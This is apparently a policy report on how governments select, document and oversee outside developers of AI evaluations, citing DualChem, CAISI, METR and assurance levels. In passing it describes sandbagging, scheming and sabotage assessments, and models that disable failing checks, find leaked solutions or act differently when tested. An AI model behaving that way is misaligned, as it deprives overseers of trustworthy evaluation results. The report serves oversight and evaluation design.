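# How governments can oversee outside developers of AI evaluations and reward good work

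## Why governments rely on outside evaluation developers

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. Governments use these tests to judge, for instance, whether a new model could help a novice make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Governments design only some of the tests, and nonprofits, universities, specialist firms and AI companies design the rest. A government therefore often has to act on the result of a test that it did not design and may be unable to repeat.

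An evaluation developer designs a test, which means writing the questions or tasks, working out how to draw out the model's abilities, and setting the scoring. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that develops or runs evaluations and is outside both the AI company and the government. A public body here means a government agency or institute with a duty to oversee AI.

One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with a US government centre and released in October 2026. As FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the questions concern "dual-use" chemistry, meaning knowledge that can be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale then tested roughly 30 leading models, which answered about half of the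 questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dual-use.

### Developing, conducting and interpreting

DualChem involved three jobs. Developing an evaluation means choosing a risk, turning it into something a test can measure, and building the test. Conducting it means running the test on a model. Interpreting it means deciding what the scores imply about danger and what to do about them. The government chose chemistry, and Scale built the questions and ran them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to do the analysis and make the policy decisions.

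In practice, the jobs of developing, running and interpreting a test overlap. An official who reads that the best model scored 67% cannot tell whether to worry without knowing how hard the questions are, what a novice would score without AI, and how hard the testers tried to get past refusals. All of this requires knowing how the test was developed. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, makes the same point and adds that developers can need extensive access to the model. Many tests depend on elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do by trying different prompts, tools and amounts of computing. Sometimes a developer can only work out how to do this by trial and error on the particular model. The developer then needs about as much access as the people who will run the finished test, and has in effect started running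 it.

Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, divides the work differently, into generating facts about a model, as a test of dangerous capabilities does, and analysing evidence, much of which the company itself will have reported. He doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills seem to him so different.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced AI models, lists three functions for third-party assessment. In "confirmation", outsiders rerun or review the company's own tests. In "robustness" work, they bring their own tests. In "supplementation", they design tests for the company's internal use, usually because the company lacks an expert in some field. The outsider both designs the test and answers for its method only in robustness work. A law that regulates "auditors" or "assessors"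 may therefore cover the people who run or judge a test but not those who designed it.

### The main organisations in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is a directorate of the science department and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The institute also maintains Inspect, a free software framework for evaluations, which other institutes and independent evaluators use. But it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to hold new models back from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days.

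The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The government renamed it in 2026, though much of the literature still calls it CAISI. NIST's page under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its remit as making voluntary agreements with AI companies and evaluators and running unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies with new agreements.

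CAISI is small and unsettled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. It still issues guidance on method, and later in November it sought comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about tests of "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.

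METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit outside evaluator, studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded by donations, including money from the British institute, and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing that risk. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is seven times CAISI's yearly funding, though the commitments may be spread over several years.

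METR's role has shifted. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything, and talked about helping governments and other auditors run protocols that METR designs. By mid-2026 it was assessing companies itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk report for which its staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

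Apollo Research specialises in "scheming", where an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving the nonprofit that housed it to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and that it had taken money from investors. It now sells a tool for monitoring AI agents alongside its evaluations. In July it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, as input to the document OpenAI published with the model. AVERI, a newer organisation, audits AI companies' safety practices. Scale AI, which developed DualChem, is an ordinary commercial firm.

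### Four ways to get an evaluation built

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four approaches. In the simplest, a public body develops the whole evaluation itself, perhaps consulting other government experts. It can then use classified information, keep the test secure and stay independent of the AI companies. They favour this approach for testing whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, since such tests may require secret data on pathogens and deep access to the model. But it costs a lot and does nothing to build up a supply of outside developers. NIST took on some work of this kind in July 2026, when it launched a platform that grades models in selected areas using its own data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

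A public body can also develop an evaluation jointly with contracted experts. This brings in specialist knowledge, can keep classified material available, and makes the work easier for officials to oversee because they take part in it. However, it is expensive and requires coordination. DualChem comes close to this model, though it was developed under a joint research agreement. The two sides announced that agreement in February 2025, and the first benchmark followed twenty months later. Some of the delay may have come from upheaval at the centre rather than from the difficulty of working together.

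Under the third approach, outsiders develop evaluations independently with funding from others. A public body might publish a call for proposals and give grants to the most promising academics or research groups. Several teams can then work on the same problem, replicate each other's work and try methods that a cautious agency would avoid. However, officials can't see how the work is done and may struggle to judge its quality. This category includes grants from AI companies as well as public bodies, but oversight needs to distinguish between them because developers funded by a company have a reason to please it that publicly funded developers lack.

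Last, the AI company can build the test itself, voluntarily or because a law requires it. It knows the model best and the work is comparatively cheap, but it also has the most to gain from a good result.

These strengths and weaknesses are reasoned judgements that nobody has measured for AI. They are based partly on an earlier comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries, where governments or government-appointed private auditors did more of the auditing when risks were high and information was sensitive. That comparison covered conducting and judging audits, so it applies to designing tests only by analogy, though the analogy is plausible.

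Governments rely on outside developers partly because much of the expertise and data is in the private sector. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that agencies are slow to build skills in new fields and wary of spending public money on uncertain ones. They also warn against letting one institute become a single point of failure. Events in 2026 support that warning. CAISI went without a permanent head for months, and the British institute lost access to new models because of a decision in Washington. Some governments also want to build up an industry. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the British government estimated that the country's AI assurance industry, which sells checks on AI systems, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support.

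### Conflicts of interest and the information gap

An AI company that designs the test for its own model has an incentive to design one the model will pass, and the incentive grows when regulators act on the result. The company could write easy questions, but it could also get a false result from a sound test by changing how the model behaves. Thurnherr and colleagues point to research on "sandbagging", in which people prompt or train a model to hide particular abilities or to hit a chosen score.

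Third parties have a milder form of the same problem. An evaluator that needs repeat business from the companies whose models it tests may lose the next contract if it reports a harsh finding. Some evaluators refuse the companies' money. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free access to their models. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI similarly turns down cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

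An evaluator that refuses cash can still face pressure, because it can't test unreleased models if it loses access to them. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) treats independence as a matter of who decides which systems the evaluator sees, which questions it may ask, and whether it may publish the answers. By that measure, a paid evaluator can be more independent than an unpaid one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the case when it says that safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. Public bodies run tests too. CAISI, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and test without a company's permission. The claim is close to the truth for unreleased models, which even the British institute can test only with the companies'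 goodwill.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that outside results are hard to compare without technical standards. Even if all of this is true, companies still have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own systems, so a public body has to look at evaluators' competence as well as their independence.

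A public body may also lack independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics cited by ABC News feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

The public body usually knows less than the company or the evaluator, except where classified information is involved. The company knows how it trained the model and what earlier tests found, and the evaluator knows how it built its test and what went wrong. There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. Scale kept DualChem's questions private because a model that has seen a test can score well without having the ability it measures. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information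 necessary", to protect trade secrets and the models themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) restricts the details of a non-public model to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it by codename.

Officials often receive a conclusion without all the evidence behind it. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult, and distinguishes reports that withhold the company's secrets from those that withhold the assessor's own. He places the dangerous-capability tests of METR and the British institute in the second group. An official who reads such a report may have no way to tell whether the test had construct validity, meaning how well it measures the ability or risk it is supposed to measure. For example, a hacking exercise might test skill at puzzles but be a poor measure of the ability to carry out real attacks. Checking for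 faults like this is called verifying the evaluation, and it is a separate job from checking the AI model.

### Registration, accreditation, certification and licensing

Governments can give outside developers several kinds of official standing. Registration puts a developer on a public list once it has supplied certain information, with little or no test of competence. Accreditation is formal recognition, after an assessment, that an organisation is competent to do a particular kind of evaluation, so accreditation for chemistry tests would not cover tests of hacking. Certification is a statement, usually from an accredited organisation, that a product, system, process or person meets a standard. Licensing is the most restrictive, because only approved organisations may do the work.

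This report uses "accreditation" and "certification" as standards bodies do. Thurnherr and colleagues define the terms differently. They prefer accreditation because it would let a public body endorse a developer without reducing the number of developers in the field, which they see as a risk of certification. In standards bodies' terms, that is mainly a risk of licensing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also use the words loosely when they suggest that the UK Accreditation Service could "certify" firms fit to test AI for critical infrastructure, which standards bodies would call accreditation. Bogen found that people also use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "assurance" interchangeably, and warned that this leaves them expecting different things from the same exercise.

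For a public body that relies on outside developers, oversight comes down to nine tasks, in roughly this order:

1. Choose which evaluations to leave to outside developers.
2. Set out what those developers have to document.
3. Check that an evaluation works.
4. Decide whether to register, accredit or license developers.
5. Set rules on conflicts of interest.
6. Settle who appoints and pays evaluators, so that accuracy earns a reward.
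7. Fund better evaluations through grants, bounties and shared tools.
8. Use legal mandates, legal protection and liability where money and reputation fall short.
9. Inspect evaluators, impose sanctions on those who do bad work, and find the staff for all of this.

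## Choosing which evaluations to leave to outside developers

Who designs a test largely determines how much oversight a public body must provide later. Officials who build a test themselves know where it is weak. If they leave it to a university or a specialist firm, they need documents and checks to make up for not seeing it built. If they leave it to the company whose model will be tested, they also need protection against a test that makes the model look better than it is.

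Some uses of AI need no outside test. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that, before engaging anyone, officials ask whether this use of the system needs an evaluation and whether an independent body has to carry it out. The paper is about independent verification organisations, the state-designated AI auditors that California's SB 813 provides for. These organisations run and judge evaluations and need not design them, but the same questions make sense for design. An employer might use one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs outside evaluation. The answer depends on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be, how autonomously the system acts, and whether an existing regulator can already assess it. Kalkar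 and colleagues want lawmakers to set these criteria so that evaluators do not decide for themselves which risks deserve attention.

### Eight criteria for choosing a developer

For the remaining tests, Thurnherr and colleagues offer a list of criteria and a way to sort developers. They announce nine criteria in their abstract but number only eight in the text, four about the risk and four about the testing method.

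The first risk criterion is the expertise an evaluation requires. Even writing a simple set of questions about viruses may require a virologist. A government can build such expertise over time, especially when the public is already worried about the risk. The second criterion is secrecy. Some private employees hold security clearances, but large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material. But much of the work on biological risk needs no secret information. For example, a test can measure how well a model troubleshoots a laboratory method.

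Urgency matters more when serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, and the job should then go to the developer who can build one fastest. The last risk criterion is the developer's incentive to prevent the harm. The worse the harm, the more closely the developer's interests should match the public's. Where the interests of companies and third parties both differ from the public's, government should do more of the work.

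Access to the model is the most complicated of the method criteria. Outside developers can write many tests without seeing the model. They need more access if the company plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model for harmful purposes, so a realistic test has to allow for that. Weights can also leak, so Thurnherr and colleagues suggest testing some closed models as though their weights were public.

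Access is also the criterion most likely to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes solid academic agreement that secure facilities and procedures can give outsiders deeper access, but also a gap between what is possible and what companies have put in place. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators in their companies with privileges like an employee's. Such arrangements could qualify outsiders for work that only insiders could do before, though there are already tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

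The other method criteria are cost (of data, expert time and computing), the technical skill required, and how easily a public body can verify that the test works. Officials can more safely leave a test to an outside developer if they would notice that it had failed. Failures are easier to notice when the developer documents the work and follows existing standards, or when other researchers have replicated the method.

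### Sorting developers: three examples

Officials first rule out every developer that lacks the necessary skill, clearance, access or money. They then compare the rest by speed and efficiency, and by whether each is independent enough given how serious the harm is. A developer with a conflict of interest can still qualify if the public body would notice soon enough that a test did not work.

Thurnherr and colleagues work through three cases, including the test for detailed instructions on advanced biological weapons, which they would keep inside government. Outsiders would need both classified data and deep access to run this test. The classified data are harder to get because a company can give outsiders deep access but not security clearances.

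When the worry is instead about published biology, researchers can run an uplift study on a task that might contribute to making a weapon. This takes subject experts but no secrets, and usually no special access. For these evaluations, the recommendation is that public bodies fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that officials can verify. The recommendation would change if there were a plan to release the model's weights, because outside developers would then need deeper access.

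Thurnherr and colleagues expect uplift studies to be fairly cheap to develop, because they involve no long technical process. Running them may cost much more. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) drew on eleven specialists to estimate the staff that different evaluations need. They estimated that experiments on how people interact with a model needed fewer than five full-time staff for a month in early 2024, and would need 10 to 100 staff one to three years later if the risks proved critical. A grant that covers only the design could therefore produce a test that is too expensive to run.

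The remaining case is testing for misuse of a model in cyberattacks with "black-box" tests, in which testers see only what goes into the model and what comes out. Security experts work both inside and outside government, much of the information is unclassified, and the developers don't need deep access to the model, so the answer is the same as for uplift studies. That answer would change if testers had to examine the model's inner workings or build the test around a secret weakness in a power grid, because fewer outsiders could do the work and the case for government doing it would be stronger.

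In these examples, the choice of developer depends almost entirely on whether a test needs classified information or deep access. Thurnherr and colleagues also consider the size of the possible harm and the uncertainty about the risk. All three cases score high on harm. The test for advanced biological weapons scores lower on uncertainty than the other two, which ought to favour outside developers, yet it is the one that stays in government. A public body could reach the same answers with a much shorter rule, by keeping the tests that need secrets and paying several outside developers for most of the rest.

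### How other industries divide the work

Thurnherr and colleagues adapted their framework from Stein and colleagues, and the two groups share authors, so their agreement is not independent support. But the earlier study draws on evidence from outside AI. For each of nine audit regimes, the researchers asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. The regimes cover aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All are American except the platform regime, which is European.

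Public bodies did more of the work where "criticality" was high, a term that combines how uncertain the risk is, how badly it could hurt third parties, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They also did more where a few firms dominated the market, because a market with many firms needs more audits than a public body can easily carry out itself.

The regulator takes part in all three steps for nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft, medical software and online platforms, and in two for defence contractors. In the other four regimes it only helps to develop the standards. So regulators help write the standards even where they leave the evidence to others, whereas governments often leave the design of AI tests to outsiders. The comparison is loose, because writing standards for an industry is a broader job than designing a test for a model, but it is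 still a reason for a public body to stay involved in design when private firms do the rest.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need more than black-box access. They would leave most governance audits, security audits and black-box tests to a private market under public oversight.

Their evidence supports this only in part. They recorded who does the work but did not measure how well it turns out or show that criticality caused the division of work. Their measures are also rough. They judged uncertainty partly by counting pages of international standards, and they rated the potential harm from securities ratings as low, although inflated ratings misled investors before the 2008 financial crisis. They scored AI between 1.7 and 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all the factors. Power-grid cybersecurity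 scored 1.86 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, so AI could rank below both or above both.

Their account of how oversight regimes change is more useful. In aviation, medical products and some kinds of cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to information, wrote more standardised guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over work from officials. A government could do the same with AI evaluations. It could build the first tests of each new kind itself and hand routine ones to outside developers.

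Delegation can go too far, even in a closely supervised industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

### Matching the depth of scrutiny to the risk

A public body also has to decide how deep the scrutiny should go. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit of a leading AI company. Auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust at the lower levels and check more of it directly at the higher ones, until they can rule out deliberate deception as well as honest error.

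| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box testing of several model versions, plus some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between policy and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; logs; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
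| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The levels grade audits of companies, so they apply more directly to the people who run and judge tests than to those who design them. A public body commissioning a test can still use them by deciding how much harm a false reassurance would do, choosing a level, and looking for developers who can work at that level. For example, auditors doing a level 1 audit might find no sign, after three weeks of black-box testing, that a model gives reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. That may be enough if the concern is amateurs,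 but it is weak evidence about what a well-funded group could get from the model over several months.

At level 2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and look for sandbagging. They also check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. Level 4's standard of proof comes from arms control verification, and this level would probably need government involvement.

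Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the general minimum for the most capable AI systems and want the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon. They do not otherwise say which systems should get which level, and they stress that their cost figures are very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but guessed that both might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment. One obstacle is secure access. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both the evaluator's secrets and the company's, but only on small models not in commercial use.

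Stein and colleagues would give the most sensitive work to public bodies or to specialists those bodies appoint. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditing under public oversight, because governments struggle to build and keep expertise and because private auditors spread power over AI among more institutions. Some of that second group work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in who does the work. Neither group has evidence from AI that its arrangement works better. The dispute matters less for tests that need classified data, since only officials and people with clearances can do them.

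### Where the criteria leave officials to judge

Thurnherr and colleagues do not weight their criteria, and they acknowledge that their framework is not a detailed algorithm. The criteria will often conflict. Suppose a company could build a test for a new hacking ability in two weeks, while a university would need six months. Urgency is a reason to choose the company, but the university would be more independent, and the framework gives no way to weigh the two criteria. A public body can at least rank its criteria before it knows who has applied, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit a favoured applicant.

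Sometimes officials will have few developers to choose from. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with AI companies' own staff and the evaluators those companies hire. If only two groups can do the work and both have close ties to the industry, comparing their suitability won't help much, and officials will have to pay for new capacity or build the test themselves.

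Officials have to estimate how easy a test will be to verify before it exists, which is hard without documentation or replications to consult. Their estimates are least reliable for new kinds of test, where mistakes are also most likely. Officials can reduce the guesswork by making documentation a condition of funding and by paying for a small pilot first. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that evaluators disclose when no sufficiently reliable method exists for a question. In that case, it makes more sense to fund research on methods than to order a finished test.

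A public body that delegates all its testing may lose the skill to judge the tests. Nobody has measured this for AI, but Stein and colleagues advise AI safety institutes to build expertise by doing audits themselves, and warn that private firms may not share what they learn from inside access. Thurnherr and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that in the long run public bodies could concentrate on overseeing a private market, which would give officials less practice at building tests.

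A legal duty to evaluate does not solve this problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts thirty provisions that place such a duty on a national authority, but an authority could meet that duty by running tests that others wrote. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call this "execution without design" and give the example of the EU AI Office's role in joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. The European Commission has committed to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027.

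Governments could come to depend on each other in the same way. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading AI companies might develop the most critical tests for other institutes. That would save money, but a decision by one government could then stop work in another country, as happened to the British institute in September 2026.

Adan and colleagues also distinguish two levels of authority over design: the framework (what counts as harm, how to score answers and how to analyse the results) and the content (the tasks, data and languages). A public body with few staff could keep control of the framework and contract out the content. It would gain outside expertise while its officials kept making the decisions they need to understand when they read a score. Building a few tests from start to finish would give them more practice, though no study shows how many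 would be enough.

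## What evaluation developers should have to document

A public body that did not build a test has to judge it from the developer's records, even if evaluators get better access to AI companies. After AI companies promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make the results useful. Suppose an evaluator spends a month inside a company, reads its code, interviews its engineers and reports that nothing looked alarming. Officials can do little with that report unless they know what the evaluator looked for, how thoroughly, and what would have counted as a bad result.

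*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it. Evaluation developers should therefore record which version of the model they tested, for how long and with what access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for similar openness from evaluators who work inside companies.

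Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising that work around the company's safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or disprove each claim and report the result publicly, which would give officials a definite statement to check. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

### The risk, the claim and the tasks

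The record should start with a risk model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and at what point the AI would help. Suppose a developer offers a test of whether a model can help an untrained person fix failed experiments with viruses. The risk model might be that such a person can find published instructions but gets stuck when a step goes wrong. But officials may know that getting the materials is harder. In that case, the test measures something less important than the developer thinks, however carefully it is scored.

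Developers should next document the claim that the result will support. Nine countries and the European Union have issued guidance for third-party evaluators through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), they ask evaluators to define the ability being tested precisely before they run anything, and to acknowledge what the definition leaves out. In the virus example, the claim might be that the model can diagnose faults in written descriptions of common procedures as well as a trained virologist can. Without a written claim, a developer can run the test first and then describe the result as evidence about "biological risk" in general.

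Construct validity depends on both the claim and the tasks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) judge it by how well a score supports a particular claim, so a test can be valid for one claim but not another. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly.

GPQA is a respected benchmark, a fixed set of difficult science questions used to compare models. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe how people often use GPQA scores to support inflated claims about reasoning. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level science questions, but weaker evidence that it reasons well, because it could answer some of the questions by recalling facts. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that officials ask what someone is claiming, what the test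 covered, and whether the two match.

The developer should also document where the tasks came from and how it chose them, since this would expose an unrepresentative selection. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a developer that took every virology question from textbooks would miss the faults that textbooks don't discuss.

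Officials also need to know whether models could have seen the questions in training, a problem called contamination. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, adds that companies often "teach to the test" by training on similar material, which makes models hard to compare even when no question has leaked. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probably suffered from contamination. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind written by researchers. A developer can guard against contamination by keeping some questions private and recording which ones it has released.

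### Elicitation, scoring and limits

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out. To tell which, officials need a record of how the testers tried. The International Network asks evaluators to note each change to the prompts or settings, including settings they discarded, along with why they made the change and what effect it had. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were, the model may have refused to do something harmful that it knows how to do, and a careless reader could mistake the refusal for ignorance.

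Trying many prompts creates the opposite risk, a score that is too high. Testers who adjust their prompts until the model does well on certain questions, and then report the score on those same questions, have partly fitted the method to the test. The Network's guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
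- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for improving the prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which testers do not look at until the final run.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a developer with a very large set of questions can tune on a smaller share. But a test with 200 questions would leave only about 40 to 60 for the final score, so the developer also has to report how uncertain that score is. The best model scored 67% on DualChem's 600 chemistry questions. If those questions were a random sample of a larger pool, the standard error would be √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600), or about 1.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 71%. With only 50 questions, the interval would run from about 54% to 80%, and an official comparing two models could easily mistake chance for a real difference.

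Developers should have to document how they score a test, which can matter more than the number of questions. Some tests give the model several attempts at each task and count a success if any attempt works. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The 89% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying and recognise success, and the 20% figure to a user who gets a single chance. If a developer reports only "the success rate", officials have to guess which figure it is.

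When another AI model grades the answers, as often happens, the developer should show that the grader agrees with human experts on a representative sample. Otherwise, officials will not know whether the grader rewards confident but wrong answers. Manheim asks whether 90% is an excellent score or merely a good one, and officials cannot tell without knowing what people score on the same questions.

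Some faults don't show up in average scores. The International Network warns that models sometimes find the answers online, disable a check they are failing, or discover a solution left in the test environment. They may also behave differently when the prompt suggests a test. Evaluators can catch some of this by reading the full logs, which contain everything the model received and produced and the grader's decisions. Developers should keep these logs and the exact versions of the model and the code, which anyone would need to rerun the test later under the same conditions.

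Finally, the developer should state the limits of the result. In the virus example, it might say that the test used only written questions, that no novice took part, and that the testers spent three days on elicitation. An official who reads this is less likely to treat a low score as proof that the model is safe.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Many published benchmarks lack parts of this record. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 522 with a keyword search and a language model. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each one defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

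Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". In 27%, the researchers chose at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 32% compared models with a human baseline. About 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

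These figures describe what researchers reported, which is an imperfect guide to quality. Some researchers may have made checks that they did not publish, and a written justification can be wrong. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and when second reviewers recoded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it covered language-model benchmarks in general rather than the tests that governments use for dangerous abilities. It is good evidence that peer review does not guarantee a well-documented test, but it does not show how common these faults are in government testing.

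An earlier paper, BetterBench (2024), collected good practices for the whole life of a benchmark. Bean and colleagues thought it was still hard to identify concrete ways to achieve construct validity, so they wrote a checklist for it.

A newer review, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), examines 56 benchmarks using two ideas from psychology. Convergent validity means tests of the same ability give similar results, and discriminant validity means tests of different abilities do not. For example, if models' scores on a hacking test closely matched their scores on a general knowledge quiz, the hacking test might not be measuring anything specific to hacking. Officials can look for such patterns without relying on the developer's explanation. However, newer models tend to be better at most things, so even sound tests of different abilities may produce similar rankings.

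### Official guidance and its status

Most official guidance is for people who run tests, and much of it is voluntary or still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft by CAISI on tests that software can run and grade. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including AI companies and third parties. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, CAISI asks them in the draft to report confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far.

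NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced a companion report on statistics, AI 800-3, in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* explains that evaluators often rely on unstated assumptions and confuse different measures of performance. For instance, a model's accuracy on 200 particular questions is a different quantity from its accuracy on all the similar questions someone could have written.

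NIST has also drafted AI 200-2, a general method for designing evaluations. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the method has four stages and helps organisations build their own tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute contributes through the International Network, whose guidance builds on the AI 800-2 draft. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that the Network had completed this guidance, its first, in July. The EU's rules are in the code of practice, which the AI Office oversees and AI companies may choose to sign. As the Network's guidance notes, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is correct for the conditions of the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. These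 requirements apply to the companies, so they affect an outside developer only when a company uses its test.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Whom or what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | First draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 | Running automated benchmarks and reporting the results |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published February 2026 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results |
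| NIST AI 200-2 | First draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 | Organisations designing their own evaluations |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | First draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 | Evaluating uplift |
| International Network guidance | Complete, July 2026 | Third parties running existing automated tests |
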